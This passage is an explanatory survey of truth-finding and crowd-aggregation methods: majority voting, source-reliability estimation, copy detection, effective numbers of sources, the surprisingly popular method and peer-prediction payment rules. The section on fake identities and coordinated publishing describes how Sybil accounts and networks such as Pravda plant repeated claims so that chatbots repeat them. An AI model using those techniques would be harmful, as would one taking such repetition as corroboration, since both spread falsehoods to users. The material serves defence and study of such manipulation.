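Shared bias also causes trouble at lower error rates, because a source whose mistakes lean the same way as the group's looks closer to the group than its accuracy warrants. If nothing is known about how sources err, Meir and colleagues can guarantee only that closeness separates a source with more than nine times the average error from one with less than the average. They prove that no stronger guarantee of this kind exists. Error rates on yes-or-no claims cannot exceed 100%, so for such claims the guarantee is useful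 only if the average error rate is below about 11%.

### How much the methods gain over a majority vote

Waguih and Berti-Équille reimplemented 12 algorithms and ran them on five real datasets. The table gives precision, which is the share of the values an algorithm accepted as true that matched the answer key.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 98.0% | 3-Estimates, 99.4% | LTM, 85.5% |
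| Flights | 82.1% | Accu, 91.1% | SimpleLCA, 68.0% |
| Weather | 63.1% | TruthFinder, 64.4% | AccuSim, 50.8% |
| City populations | 82.1% | AccuNoDep, 85.4% | 2-Estimates, 67.8% |
| Biographies | 70.7% | 2-Estimates, 70.9% | Cosine, 70.4% |

LTM is a probabilistic model, and Cosine is related to 2-Estimates. The table omits a maximum-likelihood method that scored 100% on the book data, because that method ran on a reformatted version of the data.

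A different method performs best on each dataset, and 2-Estimates ranks first on biographies but last on city populations. Waguih and Berti-Équille report that the best method beats a majority vote by an average of 3.2 percentage points, but the gain varies widely and comes mostly from the flight data. This figure overstates the gain to expect in practice, because finding the best method for each dataset required the correct answers. Someone without those answers could easily pick a method that does worse than a majority vote, and on all five datasets the possible loss is larger than the possible gain.

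*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared many of the same methods on websites that publish stock and flight data. On one day's data, the most common value was right for 90.8% of stock items and 86.4% of flight items. The best method for stocks reached 93.0%, which was no better than the best single website, though one would need to know which website that was. The best method for flights was AccuCopy, which discounts copied values. It reached 94.3%, but on stocks it was less accurate than choosing the most common value.

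In the same study, the researchers also tested the voting rules separately from the reliability estimates. TruthFinder scored 79.3% on flights when it estimated reliability itself, below a majority vote, and 95.7% when the researchers supplied reliabilities measured against the answer key. Every method beat the majority vote on flights when given the measured reliabilities, so the problem lay in estimating who was reliable. A group of inaccurate websites shared the same data, and their agreement made them look accurate.

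With paid workers and volunteers, the gains also depend on the task. Meir and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 15 questions and measured how much each method closed the gap between a simple majority vote and a vote weighted by the workers' true error rates. On an image-labelling task with 15 workers, Dawid-Skene closed 79% of the gap and closeness closed 65%. When 30 people predicted whether certain events would happen, Dawid-Skene closed between 2% and 11% across four versions of the experiment, and closeness between 2% and 14%. On BinaryDots, a two-choice task, Dawid-Skene made the results slightly worse. Every algorithm performed best for at least one combination of dataset and sample size.

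These methods often hardly change the answers. *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared Dawid-Skene with two other ways of estimating the true sentiment of a text and found that their estimates were almost identical, with a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.98 out of 1. People can also reasonably disagree about the sentiment of a sentence, and a single corrected label then discards information, as a later section discusses.

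Small differences in score between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The answer key for the city-population data covers only 301 values, and the best method got just ten more of them right than a majority vote did. In *From Appearance to Essence*, Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017) used artificial data, for which they knew every answer, to test how large a key must be to rank methods correctly. In the cases they report, the ranking of 12 methods was not fully correct until the key covered 60% of the questions. The key for the biography data covers less than 0.1% of its questions.

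### When the estimates go wrong

Many sources make too few claims for anyone to estimate their reliability. The biography data has 771,132 sources with an average of 14 claims each, but one source made 2.8 million, so the typical source made fewer than 14. Some questions also have few reports. In the book data that Fang and Wang examined, one book had 55 sources, while some others had only one. If each question has only one report, there is no agreement to measure, and Dawid-Skene returns the reports as the answers.

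Larger error tables make this shortage worse. A question with four possible answers requires 12 error rates per source, and some of them concern rare answers. Of the 9,068 clips in *DAiSEE*, only 61 ended up in the lowest category of engagement, so there was little evidence about how any one annotator labels such clips. Waguih and Berti-Équille give a small example of what can happen when evidence is scarce. Four sources name the employers of four researchers, and one source is right about all four. TruthFinder gives every source the same trust score and identifies the correct employer for only one researcher.

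A single reliability score per source also hides differences between topics. If a website is right on 95% of sports questions and 55% of medical ones, and answers equal numbers of each, its overall reliability is 75%. Its log-odds weight is then 1.10 on every question, when it should be 2.94 for sport and 0.20 for medicine. In the stock data, Bloomberg was right only 83% of the time, against more than 90% for four other popular financial sites. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* suggests that Bloomberg may define some statistics, such as earnings per share, differently, which would have no bearing on the accuracy of its share prices.

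The obvious remedy is to estimate each source's reliability separately for each type of fact, but this leaves fewer reports for each estimate. When the researchers tried it with one of the Accu methods, precision rose from 91.1% to 93.0% on stocks and fell from 84.4% to 83.3% on flights. An AI system therefore has to balance the risk of mixing different types of fact against that of estimating from too little data.

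A misconception that most sources share is harder to deal with because more data does not help. If two of five sources are always right and the other three give the same wrong answer on one claim in five, the three outvote the two every time the groups differ. Starting from the majority, the first round gives the three a reliability of 100% and the two a reliability of 80%, the reverse of their true reliabilities, and later rounds do not correct this. The reports would be the same if the three were always right and the other two shared a misconception, so no calculation on the reports alone can distinguish the two cases.

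Errors of this kind occur in real data. The flight researchers examined 20 mistakes by their best method, and in seven of them more than half of the sources gave the wrong value. Waguih and Berti-Équille created artificial data in which 80% of sources always gave false values and 20% always gave true ones. When each question had few different values, most methods did worse than random guessing. They improved as the number of values rose, because the false reports were spread over more alternatives. The same risk applies to a panel of language models, which may have learned the same mistake from the same documents.

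Finally, the repeated rounds can settle on a poor solution even when the model's assumptions hold. EM finds a local maximum, a set of estimates that small changes cannot improve, though a very different set may fit better. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that it is generally hard to say how good EM's solution is. In the example of the ten petrol stations, if the procedure starts from B's reports instead of the majority's, B's error table contains only perfect scores, and every later round gives B's answers again. The final answer is that stations 6, 7 and 10 are out of fuel as well as the first three. The observed reports are about one-sixth as probable under these estimates as under the solution that treats A as reliable, but the procedure cannot move from one to the other.

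Running EM from several starting points and keeping the solution with the highest probability helps with this problem, but not with the reversed solution, which always fits equally well. Some methods also fail to give a stable answer. According to Waguih and Berti-Équille, results from 3-Estimates varied from run to run, LTM needed more than 100 runs to produce a dependable average, and SimpleLCA and GuessLCA produced no usable result on the biography data after 500 rounds.

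## Copied, shared and coordinated reports

The methods described so far mostly assume that sources err independently. When that assumption fails, as it did for the flight websites that shared their data, ten reports may provide no more evidence than one.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two sources, each right 70% of the time, both say that a claim with even prior odds is true. If they err independently, the odds become (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, and the claim is 84.5% likely to be true. If the second source copied the first, the probability is 70%. The system receives the same two reports in both cases, so any single probability it gives will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

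### The effective number of sources

Most dependence is partial. Witnesses talk to one another before they give statements, and journalists add their own reporting to the same agency story. Let r be the average correlation between two sources' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then n sources carry about as much evidence as a smaller number of independent ones:

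effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For 100 sources with r = 0.1, this gives 100 / 10.9, or about 9.

| Correlation r | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

However large a group of witnesses is, if their errors have a correlation of r, they can't provide more evidence than 1 / r independent witnesses. If the errors of the Lexington militiamen had a correlation of 0.5, for example, a thousand of their signatures would provide less evidence than two independent witnesses.

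Bara credits the formula to Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965 for survey sampling. The formula follows from splitting each source's error into a part that all the sources share, with variance S, and a private part, with variance P. Averaging n reports reduces the private variance to P / n but leaves S unchanged, so the average has an error variance of S + P / n, compared with S + P for a single report. Dividing S + P by S + P / n gives the effective number, with r = S / (S + P).

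The formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors if every source has the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. For yes-or-no votes it is only a rough guide. Under the formula, about 100 sources with a reliability of 0.6 and r = 0.1 count as nine independent ones, whose majority would be right 73% of the time. But if r is 0.1 because all the sources repeat one of the group on a tenth of the claims and judge the rest independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

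Bara tested the effect with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. Each memo contained its own error. With one report per memo, the 95% ranges around the estimates contained the true revenue 94% of the time. When 32 reports on the same memo were combined as if they were independent, the ranges became far too narrow and contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, combining them the same way did no harm.

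Correcting for the shared memo kept the success rate between 85% and 94%. The rest of the shortfall arose because the model tended to misread a memo the same way each time; its reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. On Bara's figures, the shared memo alone gives r = 0.33, so 32 reports count as just under three independent ones. Adding the repeated misreadings raises r to about 0.81, so the 32 reports count as only about 1.2. Running the same model again is therefore a poor substitute for finding another document.

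Counting every group of related reports as one would also be a mistake. Two people who read the same long court record may each notice something the other missed. The second reader then adds evidence, but no more than the record contains.

### How copying distorts reliability estimates

Copying also distorts estimates of who is reliable. Suppose A and B each have a reliability of 0.8 and always say the same thing, while C has a reliability of 0.9 and errs independently. A and B agree on every claim, and each agrees with C on 74% of claims. The three-source formula then gives A and B a reliability of 1 and C a reliability of only 0.74.

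A system that relies on these ratings will always follow A and B over C. They disagree with C on 26% of claims, and C is right in 69% of those cases. The system is therefore 80% accurate, but would be 90% accurate if it followed C alone.

The system can detect the problem with a fourth, independent source, D. If D has a reliability of 0.7, the system can apply the formula to A, C and D, leaving B out, and correctly rate A at 0.8. Replacing A with B also gives 0.8. Two independent sources of that quality should agree on 68% of claims, but A and B agree on all of them. This excess agreement could come from copying, a shared data feed or a shared misconception. Each of these reduces the evidence that the second report adds, so the system can discount the pair without knowing which cause is responsible. The check depends on having enough sources outside the group and knowing which ones they are.

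### Followers and leaders

Philosophers have debated whether a dependent opinion can add evidence. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, making them intellectually "merely his clones".

Under Bayes' rule, once the guru has said yes, a follower's yes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the probability that the follower agrees if it is true, divided by the probability that the follower agrees if it is false. If a follower agrees whatever the truth, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't move, even with a thousand such followers. Followers who sometimes catch the guru's mistakes do add evidence. If one agrees 95% of the time when the guru is right and 80% when he is wrong, the ratio is 1.19, which would raise the probability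 of a claim from 80% to 83%.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea. But he argues that dependent opinions can sometimes count, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A dependent opinion can count because choosing whom to follow may itself take judgment. Suppose half of all gurus are right 90% of the time and half only 50%, so that a claim endorsed by an unknown guru is 70% likely to be true. If a follower is four times as likely to pick a good guru as a bad one, learning that this guru has a follower raises the probability to 82%. A second follower who judged the guru separately would raise it to 88%, while one who joined because the first had would add nothing.

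The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also defends giving weight to dependent opinions. She argues that people who rely on someone else can still assess that person's reliability and watch for contrary evidence, so their agreement can carry some weight.

Coady nevertheless finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and illustrates it with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people state their opinions in turn, and each hears the earlier ones. Suppose everyone has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and the first two people say yes. A third whose own evidence points to no should still say yes, because two reports outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. A thousand honest and sensible people may end up agreeing, but their agreement reflects only the first two people's evidence, so the claim is 84.5% likely to be true. If they had all written down their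 opinions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

### Detecting copies from shared errors

Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava published a method in 2009 for detecting copying between databases. It counts shared errors as stronger evidence of copying than shared correct values. A teacher comparing two exam papers reasons the same way, because two good students will share many correct answers without cheating but are unlikely to make the same strange mistake.

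Suppose each of two sources is wrong 20% of the time, every question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source.

| Outcome on one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | × 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.16 | × 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.07 | × 0.2 |

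A shared correct answer hardly changes the odds of copying, while a shared error multiplies them by 40. If the odds of copying started at 1 to 100, two shared errors would raise them to 16 to 1. The method is weaker on yes-or-no questions, where there is only one way to be wrong and a shared error multiplies the odds by about 4. A shared error is also weak evidence of copying when it is a popular misconception. Two people who both name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania have probably not copied each other.

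Without an answer key, the system has to work out which shared answers are errors. Dong and her co-authors do this in rounds. They estimate the true answers, use those estimates to look for copying, give less weight to votes that were probably copied, and then estimate the answers again. AccuCopy, the most accurate method on the flight data, works this way.

The rounds can go badly wrong if copiers are the majority at the start. The system then mistakes their shared errors for shared truths, which don't suggest copying. The accurate minority also appears to share rare mistakes, so the system may conclude that the honest sources copied one another.

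### What text alone cannot reveal

Copy detection needs many answers from each source, but an AI system often has only a few documents about a single claim. It might instead group the documents by how similar they look. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that text alone can identify common origins in every case only if identical sets of texts always have identical origins. This condition can easily fail. Two newspapers might print the same casualty figure because both copied a news agency, or because each sent a reporter to count.

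Similarity between reports can still be useful evidence of a shared origin, but it can easily mislead. Liu and his co-authors wrote sets of four texts, including product reviews, that all restated one marketing brief in different styles. Two methods that look for identical or overlapping text missed every set. A method that compares meanings found them, though the researchers had built the texts from regular templates, which made the task easier. Bara also tested a method that compares meanings. Changing how similar the reports looked changed the number of groups it found by 1.4 on average, but a fourfold change in the true number of origins changed it by only 0.04, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

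Information from outside the text can help, such as publication times, credits to a news agency or trial registration numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2026 position paper by Irwan Rahadi proposes estimating a provenance graph, which maps which documents derive from which. The system would then calculate an effective number of independent sources and give less weight to clusters of copies. Such a graph can show that two reports share an origin, but Bara points out that it cannot rule out a shared origin. Separate datasets may cover the same people, and a source that wants to appear independent can hide where its information came from.

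When the system can't tell whether reports are copies, it can average over both possibilities. Suppose ten sources with a reliability of 0.8 all affirm a claim that started at even odds. If they are independent, the claim is almost certain, and if nine of them copied the tenth, it is 80% likely. With even a 5% prior chance that they are copies, the claim is 93% likely:

odds = (0.95 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.05 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.05 × 0.2) = 14.2.

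Unanimity is a sign of copying here, because ten independent sources of this quality would all be right only 11% of the time. If copying and independence start out equally likely, three unanimous reports make the claim 86% likely, but ten make it only 82% likely, because past a certain point more agreement mainly suggests copying.

### Splitting, merging and rewording records

Language models don't reliably make these corrections. Liu and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 160 words of evidence for one side of a question, divided into one or more labelled records. Changing the number of records didn't change the words or their order. When the words all came from one document, splitting them into four records raised the probability the models gave to that side by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered it by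 9 to 32 points.

Part of this effect may come from formatting, since splitting a record also adds headings and identifiers. In a control experiment where both versions had the same number of headings and total length, all 16 shifts were in the expected direction, ranging from 0.6 to 13 points, and 12 were clearly above zero.

In the test with restated marketing briefs, splitting one brief's records raised support by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in the fourth. The order of the records mattered even more. For one model, merging four independent records lowered support by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse order. A developer therefore can't correct for splitting by subtracting a fixed amount.

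Rewording can have a similar effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Up to ten rewordings of one document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for different documents. Different documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but the gap closed as more were added. The comparison is imperfect because a language model wrote the rewordings, while the different documents were web paragraphs of varying quality. Repetition had less influence when the models had already seen evidence for both sides, though this was consistent only in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open-weight model tested.

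Redundancy can raise or lower a model's confidence. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) arranged evidence as a network and compared one path to a study with five paths to the same study. The extra paths raised Qwen3-4B's confidence in the claim from 88% to 95% but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 76% to 72%. When the models explored the network themselves, redundant paths led all four models to spend more of their steps on evidence they had already seen. Training one model to avoid this made it stop too early. In a test with six distinct sources, it reached about a third of them, while the untrained version reached more than four-fifths.

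### Two papers from one trial

Medical literature has the same problem even without copying. A clinical trial often produces a main report and several further papers, for example on side effects or longer-term results. These papers contain different information about the same patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models account for this overlap.

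In one test, the researchers gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They asked whether a later analysis of STRIVE or a report from a separate trial, ARISE, was independent of that report. The model chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when asked in separate calls to assess the combined evidence from the main report and the later STRIVE analysis, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

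The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a treatment for kidney disease. The study covers 14 clinical claims, but its original test of whether models recognise a shared trial and then allow for it used only these three. The repeated attempts used identical inputs, so they show that the model was consistent but don't count as 15 separate cases. The results are good evidence that the failure occurs, but only weak evidence of how often.

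GPT-5.5 correctly treated exact repeats and cases with no new evidence as adding nothing in all 45 attempts. It had difficulty with papers that had new content but an old origin, which a search for duplicate text would also miss.

For two further claims, Krishna and colleagues supplied trial identifiers and told GPT-5.5 to combine evidence by trial. Its errors fell from four in five to none in both cases, and it still gave credit to the trials that were independent. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the instruction. Human reviewers already work this way. Under the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, they should link all reports of one study and keep the useful information from each.

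### Fake identities and coordinated publishing

Everything so far can happen without any intent to deceive, but someone who wants to influence a system can also fake independent agreement. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant poses as many, a term that Bara traces to a 2002 paper by John Douceur. The attacker can win a simple majority vote by creating more accounts than there are honest voters. If a system estimates reliability from agreement, accounts that always agree with each other can also earn high ratings, as A and B did.

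Copy detection makes the attack harder, but a careful attacker can work around it. The attacker's accounts can answer routine questions correctly, which barely raises suspicion, and lie together only about the claim that matters. They can also occasionally disagree with one another. With the figures in the table above, one deliberate disagreement cancels the suspicion from about nine shared correct answers.

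On the web, someone can publish many pages that make the same claim, hoping that search-based AI systems will retrieve several of them. Liu and colleagues cite 2026 research on how coordinated pages can change what such systems retrieve and endorse. Bara cites another 2026 study, in which passages with varied wording created false corroboration and escaped filters for near-duplicates.

The best-known case involves Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to its test questions. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of about 5%. It linked the problem to topics that reputable outlets had covered little, where a few unreliable pages can make up most of the search results.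 The two studies used different questions, so neither rate applies to chatbots in general.

False claims can also reach chatbots without a campaign. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several responded with misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. One correction may have little effect on a system that judges a claim by how many pages repeat it.

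The most direct defence is to make identities hard to acquire, for example by requiring a verified account or a record of past contributions. Another defence is to limit the weight of each group. Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by origin before the model sees them, removing repeated content and giving each group one bounded contribution. Another copy then changes nothing, but a record with new details can still add them to its group. Wang and colleagues tested a related step that merged equivalent paths in advance. This almost eliminated the effect of redundancy on the models' confidence, and the models still responded to separate sources.

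Both approaches depend on grouping reports correctly. If three sources with a reliability of 0.8 affirm a claim that started at even odds, it is 98% likely to be true if they are independent and 80% likely if they are copies. A system that groups too little will count copies as independent evidence, and one that groups too much will ignore real witnesses who happen to use similar words. Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can avoid both errors in every case. A platform that expects organised manipulation has reason to group more aggressively. A platform that collects fuel reports from drivers can group less, because drivers have little to gain from lying and someone will soon check the pump.

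## Using what people predict others will say

A majority vote fails when most people share a misconception. To address this, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that each person give an answer and also predict how others will answer. The method then picks the surprisingly popular answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted.

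Suppose 65% of people answer yes to a question. Those who said yes expected 82% of people to say yes, and those who said no expected 62%, so the average prediction is 0.65 × 82 + 0.35 × 62 = 75%.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 65% | 35% |
| Average prediction | 75% | 25% |

The share of people who answered "no" was ten points higher than predicted, so the method picks "no", even though almost twice as many people answered "yes". The method needs only this one question, while methods that estimate reliability from patterns of agreement need many answers from each source, which are often impossible to get for a one-off legal or historical dispute.

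### Why the surprising answer tends to be right

People who know the right answer to a question often know the common mistake too, while people who make the mistake seldom suspect they are wrong. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people guess east, but the answer is west. Suppose 30% of people know this and predict that only 15% will say west, because they are aware that few others know it. The other 70% predict that just 10% will say west. The average prediction is then 11.5%, and because the actual share is 30%, west is the surprisingly popular answer.

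The general argument takes a few lines. Let a be the share of people who would say yes if the claim were true, and b the share who would say yes if it were false, with a larger than b. Everyone knows both figures but not whether the claim is true. A person who gives the claim a probability q will then predict that

share saying yes = q × a + (1 − q) × b,

which lies between b and a. If the claim is false, the actual share is b, which is lower than people predicted. If it is true, the actual share is a, which is higher. For the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, Prelec and his co-authors suggest values of 90% for a and 60% for b. Most people say yes in either case, but 60% is a poor showing for a claim that would get 90% if it were true.

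In place of an answer key, the method therefore assumes that a claim gets more support when it is true than when it is false, and that people know roughly how much more. This assumption is weaker than Condorcet's, which requires a to be above one half and b below it. It also rules out the reversed account of the reports, in which people are more likely to say yes to a false claim than to a true one.

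Slightly wrong predictions can make the rule choose the wrong answer. Suppose 97% of people say that Paris is the capital of France, 3% press the wrong button, and everyone had predicted 99% and 1%. The surprisingly popular answer is then that Paris is not the capital, because it got 3% of the votes instead of the predicted 1%. The theory assumes that respondents allow for wrong button presses in their predictions, but real respondents may not, so a system using the method should be wary of small gaps between predicted and actual votes.

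### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec and colleagues show that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Such rules include giving more weight to people who say they are more confident. The proof uses invented figures to compare the question about Philadelphia with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

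| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes before anyone considers private evidence | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is right | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is right | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 5/6 | 5/6 |
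| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |

The confidence figures come from Bayes' rule. For example, a yes voter on Philadelphia has a confidence of (7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3. The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only these must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. But the share who voted yes, two thirds on each question, is well below the 81% predicted for Philadelphia and well above the 42% predicted for Columbia.

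Even given the proof, confidence helps whenever people who are right are also surer of themselves. But when the researchers asked real people the Philadelphia question, the two sides were about equally confident, and weighting by confidence still favored the wrong answer.

### The 2017 experiments

Prelec and his co-authors tested the method on 490 items. They asked three groups about 50 US state capitals, gave another group 80 general knowledge questions, and had dermatologists judge whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence,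 but that difference could be due to chance.

Choosing the surprisingly popular answer reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On 81% of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a split between 40:60 and 60:40. When the prediction is close to even, the surprisingly popular answer is usually the majority answer.

The art prices show how the method handles shared evidence. Everyone knows that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so a person who doesn't recognise a picture sensibly guesses low. A vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Because people also predicted that most others would guess low, the method needed only about 25% of votes to choose the high price. In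 Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec also distinguishes widely known evidence from evidence concentrated in small groups.

The method cannot supply evidence that nobody has. If the available evidence is misleading, the best answer based on it may be wrong, and Prelec and his co-authors recommend including the phrase "given current evidence" in some questions.

### Later tests

Hosseini and colleagues extended the method to rankings. They asked 720 online workers 60 questions, each about ordering four countries by population, four films by earnings or four paintings by price. Predicting the frequency of all 24 possible orders would be too hard, so participants predicted only which answer or order would be most common, or how the options would rank by popularity. Combining votes with these rough predictions worked significantly better than standard voting rules, even where the votes and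 the predictions were each no better than guesses. But the researchers set two of the method's parameters using 15 questions with known answers, so this version still needs a little ground truth.

Results for future events are weaker. Rutchick and colleagues ran three preregistered studies, on American football, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball. The table shows the share of correct forecasts, with the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight for comparison.

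| Events and participants | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Same games, best scorers on a quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races, all online workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Same races, best scorers on a quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
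| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Among the more knowledgeable groups, the method always beat a majority vote, but by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games (a tie counts as half). Its advantage also depended on testing people's expertise. Among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method got 71.8% of the races right, while a majority vote got 77.3%. Rutchick and colleagues describe an earlier study of football forecasts, by Lee and colleagues, in which a majority vote also did better.

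A football result is partly luck, so there may be no informed minority to find. In the general argument's terms, a and b are then close together, and the actual share of yes votes differs little from the predictions. With 30 respondents, chance alone typically moves that share by about nine percentage points, which can easily hide such a difference. The method's best results come from questions like state capitals, where some people know the answer.

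### Paying for honest answers

Picking the surprisingly popular answer works only if people answer honestly, and *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the method assumes they do. Someone who wants "no" to win can predict that hardly anyone will say no, which makes the actual share of "no" answers look surprisingly high. People may also answer carelessly if they gain nothing from thinking.

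Paying people for agreeing with others can make their testimony less useful, because it encourages them to guess what the majority will say when the system needs an informed minority to report what they know. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx. If people are paid for agreement, someone who recognises the species but doubts that others will can expect to earn more by writing just "lynx".

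In 2004 Prelec proposed a payment rule, the Bayesian truth serum, that rewards surprising popularity instead. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, divide each person's score into an information score, which depends on their answer, and a prediction score:

score = ln(x / g) + Σ xⱼ × ln(yⱼ / xⱼ).

In the information score, ln(x / g), x is the share of people who gave the same answer as the person being scored, and g is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. In the prediction score, xⱼ is the actual share for answer j, and yⱼ is the person's prediction of it. This score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

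In the example with 65% yes votes, suppose for simplicity that everyone predicted 75%. Saying yes earns ln(0.65 / 0.75) = −0.14, and saying no earns ln(0.35 / 0.25) = 0.34. Everyone also loses 0.02 for the inaccurate prediction. All the scores sum to zero, so the rule moves money from people with unsurprising answers to people with surprising ones.

Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. This holds for the predictions because a person's best forecast has the highest expected score. It holds for the answers because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think, so someone who holds an opinion has reason to expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

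In the Philadelphia example, a person whose evidence points to no expects 71% of people to say yes, so paying people to agree with others would tempt them to say yes too. Under the truth serum, if the group is large and everyone else answers honestly, they can expect an information score of 0.32 for saying no and −0.14 for saying yes. A person whose evidence points to yes can expect 0.01 for saying yes and −0.55 for saying no, so both can expect a higher score for answering honestly.

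The proof relies on strong assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed (a common prior) and update them by Bayes' rule, and different evidence must lead to different beliefs. The group must also be so large that one answer hardly changes the totals. Carvalho and Larson consider this by far the most stringent requirement, though later versions of the rule work for small groups. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) object more to the assumption that people who see the same thing form identical beliefs. They write that they know of no situation where this is reasonable.

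Even if the assumptions hold, the rule rewards people for saying what they believe, which may be false. It can make the reports more honest, but the system must still decide what to conclude from them.

### Peer prediction and collusion

The truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which use other people's reports in place of known correct answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the original peer prediction method in 2005. Suppose a review site knows that 20% of a restaurant's diners have a bad meal, but that after one diner has a bad meal, the next has a 40% chance of having one too. When a diner reports a bad meal, the site treats the report as a 40% forecast that the next diner will also report one, and pays the first diner according to the forecast's accuracy. A diner who did have a bad meal believes that forecast, so an honest report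 has the highest expected payment. The site must know both percentages in advance. The truth serum avoids this by asking people for their predictions.

Being honest is one equilibrium, but there are usually others. If every diner writes "good" without thinking, each report predicts the next perfectly. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) lists this kind of collusion as one of the field's two main challenges, along with getting people to report honestly when they think they are in the minority.

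The truth serum makes this kind of collusion unprofitable. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the information score is ln(1 / 1) = 0. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed another solution in 2013, for people who answer many similar questions. It pays two people for agreeing on the same question and subtracts their rate of agreement across different questions:

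payment = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions.

Two people who always say yes agree all the time, both on the same question and across different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose half of the right answers are yes and two honest people are each independently right 80% of the time. They agree 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different ones, so they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

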